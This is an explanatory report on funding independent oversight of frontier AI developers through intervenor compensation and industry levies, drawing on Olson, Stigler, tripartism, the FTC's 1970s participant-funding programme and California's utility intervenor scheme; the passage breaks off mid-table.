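# Intervenor compensation and industry levies as ways to fund independent AI oversight

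## Who pays for oversight, and how the payer can influence it

Intervenor compensation and industry levies both make an industry pay for the people who check it. Intervenor compensation reimburses a consumer group or other outsider, case by case, for the legal and expert costs of taking part in a regulator's proceeding, usually only if its work proved useful. An industry levy is a compulsory charge on the firms in an industry, earmarked for a stated purpose such as running a regulator or a consumer advocate. Both are decades older than today's AI companies. California has required utilities to pay intervenors since 1981, and a fee on public companies funds the US audit regulator, which Congress created in 2002.

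The AI companies at issue are frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Statutes define them by the computing power they use and often also by their revenue or spending. Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test those models or check a developer's safety claims, and they usually need the developer's cooperation to access an unreleased model. Watchdogs publicly scrutinise and criticise developers and regulators without being hired to make an assessment. They can often work without a developer's cooperation, but they have no obvious customer.

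### What the work costs

Even routine testing is expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to test AI agents, reports that running the most expensive of three frontier models once through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software-engineering tasks, costs more than $2,200. A team that then changes the prompt or the surrounding software has to pay again. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling fast, but the total cost of running benchmarks held steady or rose, shutting out independent and academic testers. The salaries of people who can design a good test cost far more. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), when Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026 as the first outside body to place evaluators inside Anthropic, each company expected to invest at least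 $1 billion over five years.

A US federal agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider the ones it receives, but writing a comment that the agency can use takes expertise. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,698 comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI and discarded 10,452 as too slight to have much substance. Individuals wrote about four-fifths of the discarded comments.

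The same study reviews earlier research which found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, influenced final rules more than others did. But among the 2,664 comments that Tran and colleagues kept, businesses supplied less evidence for a given length than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Citation counts do not measure persuasion, and firms have other ways of reaching officials. Still, the groups outside industry that do comment seem able to provide evidence, and the difficulty is getting enough of them to take part.

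### Why the many stay unorganised

Members of the public who would gain from a rule far outnumber the firms that would lose by it, but they usually don't pool their money to hire their own experts. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone in the group enjoys the benefit whether or not they helped to pay for it, and in a large group one person's contribution hardly changes the result. Rational, self-interested people will therefore not contribute, even when they all agree on the goal. In a later dictionary entry, *Collective action* (2008), Olson wrote that someone who acts alone in a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit, and in a group of a million, a millionth.

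Suppose a proposed rule would be worth $1 to each of ten million people and would cost one firm $10 million, so that both sides have the same amount at stake. If spending $200,000 on lawyers and experts would shift the odds by ten percentage points towards whoever spent it, that shift is worth $1 million to the firm, so the firm pays. The same shift is worth only ten cents to any one member of the public. Two cents from each of the ten million would cover the bill and leave them all better off, but each person does better still by letting the others pay, and asking each person for the money would cost more than the two cents collected. Even if the rule were worth $2 to each person, so that blocking it would clearly waste money, each would have only twenty cents to gain from the spending.

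Olson described two ways a group can get its members to contribute to a shared benefit. The group may be small enough for its members to bargain with one another, as a few large firms can. Or it may have selective incentives, which reward individuals who contribute or penalise those who don't. For example, a union can make membership a condition of the job, and a medical association can restrict its journal to members. Olson compared these incentives to taxes, and observed that there was no major country where most consumers belonged to an organisation working mainly for consumers. A levy compels payment, though from the firms rather than from the public that benefits. Intervenor compensation pays the group that does the work of providing a benefit everyone shares.

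### Capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler treated regulation as something that industries buy. Political parties need votes and resources, he argued, and an industry can offer both. Voters who each lose a little have too little at stake to discover the loss, let alone resist it. His example was the quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. He thought an informed public would have voted it down. He concluded that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A regulator that comes to serve the industry it oversees is now usually called captured, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

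Stigler's evidence only partly supported his thesis. By the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, and he found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Those three factors accounted for half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He admitted that his results on occupational licensing were not robust. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the faults of Stigler's article. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version of the thesis from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which drug-safety rules may do good on balance and still favour large firms, which absorb the cost of compliance more easily than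 small ones.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies capture theory to AI, arguing that capture is more likely where technology moves fast, firms know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These conditions all hold for frontier AI. They are a reason to expect capture but don't prove that any regulator has been captured. Stigler's remedy for a captured commission was to change its political support and to reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the industry.

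### Tripartism

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) looks outside the regulator for a way to prevent corruption without losing cooperation. An inspector who deals with the same firm for years learns when to trust it, and the firm learns that good conduct earns flexible treatment. But this familiarity also leads to favours and, at worst, bribes. Rotating inspectors disrupts both the corruption and the useful cooperation.

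Their proposal, tripartism, keeps the long relationship and adds a public-interest group. The group gets access to all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. In a unionised factory, for instance, an elected safety representative would accompany the government inspector, receive the inspection report, and could bring a case that the inspector had declined to pursue. Ayres and Braithwaite designed this for enforcing existing laws. They thought writing new rules would require a wider range of groups.

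The added party deters capture by making it more expensive. In a pollution example borrowed from the political scientist John Scholz, a firm that cooperates spends $2 million and removes 100 tons of sulphur, while a firm that cheats a lenient regulator spends $1 million and removes 50. Keeping the regulator lenient is worth $1 million to the firm. If doing so costs $300,000 in lobbying and favours, the firm comes out $700,000 ahead. If three groups also have the power to prosecute, and each costs as much to win over as the regulator, the firm must spend $1.2 million to save the same $1 million. With *N* such groups and a price of *L* for each party, the firm must spend (*N* + 1) × *L*. Winning over all but one party gains it nothing, because the last can still go to court.

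Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to listen to firms. An agency does harm when it insists on the letter of a rule after a company has found a better way to cut pollution. They called the regulator's sympathy for firms that prevents this "efficient capture".

A firm can also court a public-interest group, and appointing a guardian to watch each guardian would never end. They proposed making the guardian's position contestable, as in a market where the threat of new competitors holds prices down. If all the members of many groups can see the deals their representatives make, a rival can accuse a compliant leader of selling out and take the job, or another group can compete for the seat. If every existing group has become too compliant, citizens have a reason to found a new one. This requires only enough people reading the minutes that someone occasionally raises the alarm.

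This answer depends on money, because a challenger needs staff and lawyers before it can contest anything. In the simplest version of the scheme, the state or a council of groups chooses which group takes part. A funder that pays the incumbent but not its rivals can prevent a challenge. Ayres and Braithwaite recognized part of this problem. They wrote that tripartism will not work where the weaker party lacks a base of power and information, and in a plan for nursing homes they wanted the state to fund lawyers for the residents' councils.

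Ayres and Braithwaite also called their case purely theoretical, and the evidence they had was mixed. Scholz had found less effective safety enforcement in US states where workers complained more, though bad enforcement may well have caused the complaints. Research on workplace safety committees suggested that worker representatives were more often weak than zealous. Ayres and Braithwaite hoped only for "credible watchdogs", not equal partners. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, objects that it underrates the subtle and varied ways interest groups exert influence.

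### Five sources of money

General taxation pays for most public bodies. It puts no special charge on the overseen firms, but oversight must then compete with all other public spending for money from a legislature that those firms can lobby. Philanthropy depends on a donor who cares enough to pay while others benefit for free, which Olson's theory allows for. In AI, that donor's money may come from the industry itself. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, received 38% of its 2025 revenue as unrestricted gifts from the personal holdings of OpenAI and Anthropic employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

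Under client payment, the firm being examined chooses and pays its own checker, as Anthropic does with Accenture. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money, which does not yet exist. Under a levy, the individual firm no longer decides whether to pay. The proceeds may go into a pooled fund, where a body that no contributor controls selects and pays the checkers. Under compensation after the event, an outsider does the work at its own risk and then asks for its costs, so a group without savings or lawyers willing to wait for payment may never be able to apply.

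### Four questions about dependence

The name of a funding source reveals little about how far the payer can lean on the recipient. Four questions get closer.

- *Who sets the amount?* A payer with this power can starve an overseer without ever disputing a finding.
- *Who chooses the recipient?* A firm that picks its own evaluator can look for a gentle one, and every evaluator in the market knows it.
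- *Does payment turn on the findings?* In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called for a ban on any reward that does.
- *Who can cut the money off?* An evaluator with a fixed fee and full editorial control may still soften a report if the contract comes up for renewal next spring.

The usual answers, which the details of a particular law or contract can change, are these:

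| Source | Sets the amount | Chooses the recipient | Turns on the findings? | Can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Legislature | Legislature or agency | Not formally | Legislature, often yearly |
| Philanthropy | Donor | Donor | Not formally, but renewal may | Donor |
| Client payment | Firm and checker, by contract | Firm | A contract can forbid it, but repeat business may | Firm |
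| Levy | Statute, or a public body under it | Statute, or the body holding the fund | Not formally | Legislature or courts |
| Compensation after the event | Regulator, on reviewing the claim | Groups volunteer and the regulator admits them | On usefulness, not on the side taken | Regulator, claim by claim, or legislature |

Intervenor compensation pays a group for being useful, not for reaching a particular conclusion, but the regulator that judges usefulness may be the one whose draft decision the group has just criticized.

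An evaluator can also lose things other than money. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that philanthropy and staff moving back and forth tie many of the Forum's members to the AI industry. His sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), adds the prospect of future access and of a well-paid job, either of which gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, limits on selling other services to the audited company, and disclosure of financial ties. These rules would still let the developer decide who sees the model. So would a levy, unless the law also gave the evaluator a right of access, as tripartism gives the public-interest group a right to the regulator's information.

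## US federal agencies fund public participants and then stop, 1970s to 1990s

In the 1970s several US federal agencies began to pay public-interest participants with taxpayers' money. Making the regulated industry pay would have required a new law. In *Alyeska Pipeline Co. v. Wilderness Society* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that courts could not shift a public-interest group's legal costs onto its opponent unless Congress had authorized it, and an appeals court applied the same rule to agencies. Foundations, which had helped to start many of the groups, were narrowing their grants. An agency that wanted to hear from consumers could pay them from its own budget, but only if the law allowed it.

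### Whether agencies could pay from existing funds

The law professor Barry Boyer, in *Funding Public Participation in Agency Proceedings* (1981), traces the question of whether agencies may fund participants to Students Opposing Unfair Practices. Around 1970 this group joined a case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had brought against the tyre company Firestone. The group wanted a tougher penalty and asked the FTC to cover some of its costs. The commissioners disagreed about whether this was legal, so they asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditing office, the GAO, and rules on how agencies may spend their appropriations. In July 1972 he replied that the FTC could pay the travel, transcript, legal and witness costs of people who could not afford them, if it found this necessary for a full and fair hearing. The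 FTC still did not set up a programme, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings* (1976).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, got a similar answer in February 1976 in GAO's *Authority To Provide Financial Assistance to Participants in Regulatory Agency Proceedings* (1976), but the opinion set out two tests. The strict test allowed the NRC to pay only if it could not reach its decision without the participant. The looser test allowed payment if the participant was needed to represent opposing views adequately. The NRC adopted the strict test and concluded that its power to pay was too narrow to be worth using. In December, the Comptroller General told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in GAO's *Cost of Intervention* (1976) that it could pay people likely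 to "contribute substantially to a fair determination" of the issues. This test was much easier to meet, but officials had to predict a participant's contribution before seeing it.

The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit gave the opposite answer in 1972. The year before, the Federal Power Commission was deciding whether to license a high-voltage power line through Greene County, New York. The county planning board and other intervenors asked either the utility or the Commission to pay for their lawyers and experts. The court refused to order payment because it found no clear congressional mandate to do so.

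That left open whether the Commission could choose to pay. In 1976 the Comptroller General listed the Commission among nine agencies with discretion to do so, and in December a panel of the same court sent the case back for the Commission to reconsider. The full court overruled the panel in June 1977, holding that Congress, not the Comptroller General, had to authorize the spending. Judge Lumbard, who had written the panel's opinion, dissented in *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1977), arguing that whether the Commission had to pay and whether it could choose to pay were different questions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1978.

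The Justice Department advised that the ruling bound no agency except possibly the Power Commission's successor. The Environmental Law Reporter's *NOAA Finds Implicit Authority to Assist Intervenors Despite Second Circuit's Reversal* (1977) describes how the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration went ahead with a programme. In 1978 a district court in Washington rejected the Chamber of Commerce's challenge to the Department of Agriculture, which had paid a consumer group to study proposed rules on the net weight of food. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, Judge Flannery thought a department's voluntary decision to buy information was "fundamentally distinguishable" from the Greene County case. By the end of the decade, an agency's power to pay participants depended on which court it expected would hear a challenge.

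### The Federal Trade Commission's programme

Congress had already settled the matter for the FTC in the Magnuson-Moss Act, in force from 1975. The Act confirmed the FTC's power to write binding rules for whole industries and required hearings with cross-examination. Some legislators reportedly feared that such formal hearings would shut out consumer groups, so the Act also let the FTC pay for participants' lawyers, experts and other costs. The FTC had not asked for this power. The Act capped total payments at $1 million a year, and no more than a quarter could go to businesses the proposed rule would regulate or to their representatives.

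An applicant had to show three things: that it represented an interest nobody else would represent adequately, that a fair decision required hearing that interest, and that it could not afford to take part. In 1977 the FTC published guidelines that applied reasoning very similar to Olson's theory of collective action to the means test. Applicants representing an interest with a large stake normally had to pay their own way, unless the stake was spread over so many people that none of them had much reason to contribute.

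In practice the means test excluded almost nobody. Boyer found only two applications that the FTC had apparently rejected because the applicant could pay. One came from a trade association and one from a witness who admitted that he would testify anyway. Four environmental groups with combined annual budgets above $10 million received money to take part in a rulemaking on home insulation after pleading deficits and cutbacks. The FTC could not have tested such pleas properly without second-guessing how each group ran its affairs, including whether it should close another project or raise its members' dues.

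The requirement that applicants add something new gave officials more control. In January 1976 the FTC refused to pay the Center for Auto Safety for an economic study of mobile homes, because FTC staff expected to cover the same ground. The Center replied that it could not prove its study would be different without seeing the staff's evidence, and that Congress had not meant officials to decide what an outside group should argue. The two sides negotiated a settlement. The FTC gave nothing to a Hispanic group that wanted bilingual information in food advertising, because it considered the issue outside the scope of its proposed rule. In another proceeding, a children's group overcame a similar objection after reapplying.

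The FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection initially ran the programme, although it also drafted and defended most of the proposed rules. To limit the conflict of interest, a committee of officials reviewed the applications, and in 1978 the FTC moved the programme to its General Counsel's office. Boyer examined 84 early decisions and concluded that the rule-writing staff had only slight influence over which applications succeeded. The FTC followed the staff's recommendation in 31 of the 43 cases where he found one, and the hearing officer's in 60 of 76. The staff had more influence over who applied, because at first the FTC did not publicise the programme and many groups heard of it from them.

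Michael Hirsh, a television producer who had worked on a documentary critical of funeral homes, asked the FTC for money to question witnesses at a hearing in Chicago. The hearing officer told him that he did not qualify because he was not a lawyer and did not belong to a consumer group. FTC headquarters later gave a different reason, that his application lacked detail. Hirsh, relying on sources inside the agency, believed that the FTC had denied him the money because he refused to testify as its staff wanted.

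The FTC could pay groups in advance, unlike schemes that pay only afterward, but some groups still ran short of cash while they waited for payments. It usually approved money for one stage of a proceeding at a time, which let it drop a group that had performed badly. Lawyers with more than five years' experience could charge at most $42 an hour, well below what business clients paid.

### Who received the money

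By the end of January 1979 the FTC had authorised about $1.8 million for 17 rulemakings. The one on advertising to children received $326,000. Those on mobile homes, food advertising, credit practices, funerals, used cars, eyeglasses and antacids each received between $127,000 and $155,000. Those on hearing aids, home insulation, other non-prescription drugs and health spas each received between $87,000 and $96,000. The other five, on clothing care labels, protein supplements, vocational schools, consumer loan contracts and prescription drugs, each received less than $60,000. Lawyers' fees and related costs made up 45% of the total.

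Eight groups received about two-thirds of the money:

| Group | Authorised by January 1979 | Rulemakings |
|---|---|---|
| California Citizen Action Group | $221,076 | 6 |
| Americans for Democratic Action, Consumer Affairs Committee | $190,824 | 6 |
| Council on Children, Media and Merchandising | $187,140 | 4 |
| National Consumer Law Center | $137,824 | 3 |
| National Council of Senior Citizens | $127,870 | 4 |
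| Consumers Union, West Coast office | $121,907 | 2 |
| National Consumers Congress, later League | $109,072 | 3 |
| Consumer Action, San Francisco | $107,836 | 4 |

The second group on the list was a local committee in Washington that had operated on about $2,000 a year before it took part in FTC rulemakings. It hired a law firm to do most of the work, and the same firm represented FTC-funded groups in nine proceedings. Boyer saw a risk that such a group would become "little more than a conduit" for the money. The children's council consisted of its founder, Robert Choate, and 13 other people.

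Boyer attributed the concentration partly to how few groups could do the work. By some estimates, the country had perhaps fewer than a hundred private consumer organisations, many of them short-lived. Anyone joining a rulemaking late had to master an enormous record, so the FTC came to prefer one competent consumer representative throughout a proceeding over a different local group in each city. Industry also relied on experienced lawyers who appeared repeatedly, including two former FTC commissioners. Two of the consumer groups that had repeatedly taken part told Boyer that they would not do so again, even with funding, partly because the work disrupted their normal operations and fundraising.

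He thought the trouble began with the Act, which had never settled what the money was for. The FTC should fund experts and good lawyers if a rulemaking was an inquiry into evidence, but groups with members behind them if it was a contest between constituencies. Industry lawyers exploited the second view. At the eyeglass hearings, one asked a witness from San Francisco Consumer Action how many consumers she represented and whether they had voted on her testimony. She answered that the group had 3,200 members and that about 20 people had worked on the study. The FTC mostly treated rulemaking as an inquiry into evidence, but critics then judged it by how well the groups it funded represented constituencies.

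### What the money achieved

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, paid for Boyer's research. He used FTC files, interviews and observations of hearings, and he surveyed witnesses in seven early rulemakings. About two-thirds replied. His data stop in January 1979, before the controversy over children's advertising had fully developed.

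The programme barely changed who testified. Of the witnesses who answered a question about expenses, only 6% expected a consumer group to pay them, while 22% expected a trade association to. Consumer groups paid for nine of the experts in the survey, all of whom supported the proposed rule. The FTC paid for 48, of whom 45 supported it.

Paying for lawyers made more difference. Consumer groups took little part in the legal manoeuvring before the hearings, when industry filed 104 of the 107 motions. But at the hearings, supporters and opponents of a rule faced roughly equal questioning. The groups' lawyers often had more experience than the FTC's and pursued points that its staff had missed. In the two rulemakings that reached oral argument before the commissioners, seven consumer representatives and nine industry representatives appeared. The groups' lawyers cost little compared with the FTC's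 effort. In the food advertising case, the groups' legal costs came to $64,000, while the FTC's staff time was worth $630,000 at an assumed $30 an hour.

Boyer could not tell whether any of this changed the final rules. Only one of the seven had reached final action when he stopped collecting data, and he thought no objective method could isolate one participant's influence on such a broad decision. The testimonials he gathered are weaker evidence. Two FTC chairmen praised the programme, but their agency funded it. Two hearing officers thought the consumer groups' lawyers were generally as able as industry's, while FTC staff described individual contributions as anything from "terrific" to "fairly worthless".

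The eyeglass rule is better evidence that the groups did not simply repeat the FTC's case. The FTC proposed to lift bans on advertising the price of glasses. A survey by the California Citizen Action Group suggested that consumers would make good use of honest price advertising. San Francisco Consumer Action used FTC funding to study Arizona, where such advertising was already legal. It found hardly any and warned that the rule might be "worse than doing nothing". A third funded group then attacked the San Francisco witness's credibility. Later the groups jointly supported the rule and asked the FTC to strengthen it.

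In the funeral and hearing aid cases, new FTC lawyers took over after the hearings and recommended much weaker rules. The funded groups now disagreed with the staff, and only a group that already knew the record could have made the case for the original proposals. In these two cases, the groups came closest to the third party that Ayres and Braithwaite would later propose, which could object when a regulator retreats. But they needed the FTC's money to continue.

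### Other agencies and a government-wide bill

Several agencies tried smaller programmes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began a demonstration programme in 1977, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued temporary rules in 1978. The Environmental Protection Agency wrote temporary rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which itself provided for compensation. The Civil Aeronautics Board also ran a programme. According to a GAO review, the Department of Energy had funded intervenors in only three cases, each time after inviting them to apply. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture proposed formal rules in 1979.

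The NRC declined to fund participants for reasons of principle as well as law. In 1976 it objected that such funding transferred public money "to support a private viewpoint", and said that an unelected commission should not do this without express authority from Congress.

Bills to give agencies across the government that authority reached committee hearings in both Congresses from 1975 to 1978. An American Bar Association commission backed the idea, and President Carter put it into his regulatory reform bill in 1979. The bills differed over who should choose the recipients. Carter's left the choice to each agency, while others gave it to the Administrative Conference, which had no rule of its own to defend. Boyer doubted that an outside body would choose better, because the FTC's administrators knew their colleagues and had learned to discount their recommendations, which an outsider would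 have found harder. Congress passed none of the bills. It also rejected a proposal for a separate federal agency to represent consumers, despite Carter's support.

### How the payments ended

Businesses turned against the FTC's programme as the rules multiplied. Companies were paying their own lawyers to fight each proposal, and their taxes were helping to pay for their opponents' lawyers. The US Chamber of Commerce accused the FTC of using public money to "stack the record". A newspaper columnist called the programme a slush fund, and Senator Alan Simpson called its recipients kept critics. *Kept Critics* (1981), in the magazine Reason, cited congressional testimony that 95% of the money distributed between November 1978 and May 1979 had gone to supporters of more regulation. The FTC replied that most recipients had opposed its staff's proposals in some way.

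Both claims could be true, since a group may want a stronger rule than the staff do. The 95% figure also covers only the subsidised side. Congress had created the programme because industry could already pay for itself, so splitting the money evenly would have preserved the imbalance. Congress nonetheless required a more even split when it amended the FTC's powers in 1980. It reserved at least a quarter of the fund for small businesses and others whom a proposed rule would regulate, where previously regulated parties could receive at most a quarter. It also limited any one recipient to $75,000 for a rulemaking and $50,000 in a year.

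In February 1981, a month after taking office, Ronald Reagan revoked Carter's order telling agencies to give the public an early and meaningful chance to help develop regulations. He replaced it with Executive Order 12291, which required cost-benefit analysis of major rules. The new order did not mention payments to participants, but the White House no longer urged agencies to pay them.

In December 1979 the Pacific Legal Foundation, a non-profit legal group, sued to block a regulation under which the FDA would reimburse public participants for lawyers, experts, travel and studies. Judge Young ruled against the Foundation in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Goyan* (1980), and it appealed. On 27 November 1981 a divided Fourth Circuit struck the programme down in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Goyan* (1981). Two federal appeals courts had now rejected payments that rested on an agency's implied powers.

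Congress separately barred the NRC from paying intervenors. A committee report had said that the NRC's budget for fiscal 1980 contained no money for them, but the GAO advised that the NRC could legally pay them despite the report. For fiscal 1982 Congress put the ban in the appropriations act itself. Section 502 forbade using any of the act's money to "pay the expenses of, or otherwise compensate" intervenors. The GAO read this restriction as covering even awards under the Equal Access to Justice Act, a general law that lets some parties recover legal costs from the government.

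A ban like this, attached to a spending bill, is called a rider and normally lapses with the bill. In 1992 Congress extended this one to all later energy and water appropriations acts. Similar clauses became routine in other spending bills, including the one that funds the FTC. Congress did not repeal the FTC's power to pay participants until the Federal Trade Commission Act Amendments of 1994.

### Why they ended

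Doubts about legal authority explain some of this history. They gave the NRC a reason not to start funding participants and gave the FDA's opponents a winning legal argument. But they don't explain why the FTC, which had the clearest authority of any agency, attracted the fiercest attacks. They also don't explain why Congress enacted section 502 after its own auditor had said that the NRC's payments would be lawful. If legal doubt had been the main problem, Congress could have removed it by passing one of the government-wide bills.

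Poor results are an even weaker explanation. The programme did have real faults. The FTC took two years to publish detailed criteria, did not finish its first audit of a recipient until 1978, and gave most of the money to a few groups. But critics in Congress talked mainly about who was getting the money and hardly mentioned the quality of the work. Boyer's evidence suggests that the funded groups were about as competent as other participants, but not that they improved the rules. Without a measured benefit to cite, the programme's defenders had little answer to critics who counted how many recipients favoured regulation.

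That leaves political opposition as the main cause, although opposition in Congress was not enough at first. Congress kept the FTC programme in 1980, when hostility to the agency was so strong that its funding lapsed and it briefly shut down, so the change of president probably mattered. Much of the anger was also about the FTC's rules rather than the programme, and the agency's chairman had admitted that some former staff had pursued a "vendetta" against certain industries. A programme at a less embattled agency might have lasted longer.

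The design also made the programme easy to attack. The agency proposing a rule chose which outsiders to fund before they had contributed anything, and paid them from money Congress appropriated each year. California's scheme, which survived, is based on an explicit state law, pays participants after they have contributed, and recovers the cost through utility rates.

### The office that opened 43 years later

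One federal law from the period, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, still allows payment. It provided for an Office of Public Participation at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the successor to the commission that had refused to pay Greene County's planners. FERC may compensate an intervenor that substantially contributed to the approval of a position it argued for. A group that exposed a serious flaw but won none of what it asked for would therefore not be paid. The proceeding must also be significant, and taking part without payment must cause the intervenor significant financial hardship.

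FERC did not open the office until 2021, after Congress pressed it for a plan. The following year the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, reported that only sophisticated and privileged participants still had real influence at FERC. The office helps people follow and join proceedings, but no payment to an intervenor under the 1978 provision is known.

In a study of public participation in energy regulation, Jacobs (2024) argues that modest efforts to widen participation can succeed, but ambitious ones generally falter because they conflict with the demand for expert and effective decisions. FERC's record fits that pattern, because it eventually provided the help but not the money. The energy and water appropriations acts fund FERC as well as the NRC, so the ban that Congress extended in 1992 also appears to forbid FERC from using that money for the payments that the 1978 law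 allows.

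## California pays intervenors through utility and insurance rates, 1981 to 2026

California started its intervenor compensation programme while Congress was forbidding the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to pay intervenors, and the programme has now lasted 45 years. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), whose five members the governor appoints, regulates the state's investor-owned electricity, gas, water and telephone companies. It makes those companies pay outsiders who helped it decide a case, and lets the companies recover the money from customers. A ballot measure, Proposition 103, created a similar arrangement for insurance in 1988. Neither programme needs an annual appropriation from the legislature.

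### From a commission rule to a law

The CPUC dates from 1911 and for decades worked much like a court, hearing from utilities and a few formal parties. Consumer advocates had to fight to take part. *Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, 2026) traces the first payments to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which also provided for FERC's long-delayed office. The Act encouraged states to compensate intervenors who advanced certain federal energy goals, and let those intervenors sue for their legal fees if a state did not comply. In 1979 the California Supreme Court held that the CPUC had some power of its own to award lawyers' fees, partly under the "common fund" doctrine, which lets a person who wins money for a group recover costs from that money.

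The CPUC adopted its first rules for compensating intervenors in 1980 and extended them to more kinds of case from 1981. Utilities challenged its authority to award compensation, as business groups had challenged the federal agencies. California's legislature settled the matter in 1984 by passing a law, now sections 1801 to 1812 of the Public Utilities Code, that largely confirmed the CPUC's rules. The CPUC also considered letting consumer groups ask for donations through inserts in utility bills, but the US Supreme Court found in 1986 that this could infringe a utility's right to free speech.

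### Qualifying for payment

A group that wants compensation must file a notice of intent within 30 days of the prehearing conference, the meeting at which a judge plans the case. The notice describes the work the group expects to do and estimates its cost. In one CPUC case, a group filed on 14 September 2018, 30 days after the conference.

The group must show that it represents customers. It can be a customer of the utility that also considers interests beyond its own, have customers' permission to represent them, or have bylaws that authorise it to represent residential or small commercial electricity customers.

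An applicant must also show significant financial hardship. It can open its accounts to prove that it can't afford to take part, or, if it is an organisation, show that each member's economic interest is small compared with the cost of participating. The second option writes Olson's account of collective action into law. In 2010, one group passed by comparing an average household's utility bill with the roughly $150,000 it expected to spend. The California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013) examined 20 compensation decisions from 2008 to 2012 and found that 19 of the applicants had relied on this comparison. A former coordinator of the programme told the auditor that the CPUC had deliberately made the hardship requirement easy to meet. The comparison also means that officials don't have to judge how a group spends its money, a problem that had made the FTC's means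 test unworkable.

When a notice includes a hardship claim, the judge is supposed to rule on eligibility within 30 days. The ruling may warn of duplication or unrealistic expectations of payment. A finding of hardship "in no way ensures compensation", according to Public.Law's text of *Public Utilities Code section 1804*.

The auditor found that the CPUC had failed to issue the ruling in three of the 20 cases. The group in one of those cases completed its work and claimed more than $45,000 before learning that it didn't qualify. The Clean Coalition (2020), a clean-energy group, protested against a proposed decision that found it ineligible even though the CPUC had paid it for earlier work and no party had objected.

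### Proving a substantial contribution

The group then takes part in the case by filing testimony and legal arguments and questioning the utility's witnesses. It usually has to wait for the CPUC's final decision before asking for payment, and then has 60 days to file a claim. The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a San Francisco consumer group, filed one claim on 16 February 2023, 59 days after the decision in that case.

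The request must show that the group made a substantial contribution. By law, this means its work substantially assisted the CPUC because the decision adopted, in whole or in part, at least one of the group's factual claims, legal arguments or recommendations. Work that materially adds to another party's case can also count. The group must cite the passages in its own filings and match them to passages in the decision.

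A group can lose and still be eligible for compensation. The auditor describes a decision in which the CPUC rejected a group's argument but paid the group for making it because the argument had improved the deliberations. Rancho Peñasquitos Concerned Citizens, which San Diego residents formed for a single case, opposed new power lines during the three-year proceeding on the Sunrise Powerlink. The CPUC approved the project in December 2008 and the next year awarded the group $461,000 of the $473,000 it had requested.

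The CPUC has refused to loosen the test much further. In a review that began in 1997, it rejected a proposal to pay for any good-faith participation because it thought this would make the standard meaningless. It also declined to set an expiry date for the programme, reasoning that payments would stop automatically if intervenors stopped contributing.

Courts have been stricter. AT&T withdrew its 2011 bid for T-Mobile before the CPUC could rule on it, but the CPUC still compensated TURN and the Center for Accessible Technology for their work on the case. AT&T challenged the awards in *New Cingular Wireless PCS LLC v Public Utilities Commission*, and the Court of Appeal held in 2016 that groups can be compensated for work on a case that ends early, but only if they helped bring about an actual order or ruling. The CPUC then awarded similar amounts, and in 2018 the court again faulted it for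 failing to link the money to specific successes.

Illinois set a much harder test in a 2021 law, which paid intervenors only if the state's commission adopted one of their material recommendations on a significant issue. Westbrook and colleagues report that few groups applied, and that people they interviewed thought the rule discouraged new or risky arguments. By the end of 2025 the Illinois fund held more than $6 million. A law that took effect in June 2026 now pays groups unless the commission finds their participation immaterial.

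### Hours, rates and cuts

Claims are almost entirely for people's time. Groups have to submit a timesheet that documents every hour, according to the CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Program*, and a judge and an analyst decide which hours and rates were reasonable. In one claim that the auditor examined, a group claimed 294 hours of one lawyer's work. The CPUC listed the tasks on which it thought the lawyer had spent too long and removed 36 hours. If the lawyer charged $300 an hour, the bottom of the CPUC's range for very experienced lawyers in 2009 and 2010, the group would have requested $88,200 for that lawyer and received $77,400.

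Some cuts are much smaller. The CPUC allowed another group four of the 7.6 hours it claimed for reading other parties' documents, because similar groups had needed less time. A group that doesn't divide its hours by issue risks a less precise cut, such as the 12% that the CPUC took from one award.

Across the 20 decisions, groups requested $6.1 million and the CPUC cut $788,000, or 13%:

| Reason for the cut | Amount |
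|---|---|
| Hourly rate too high | $239,000 |
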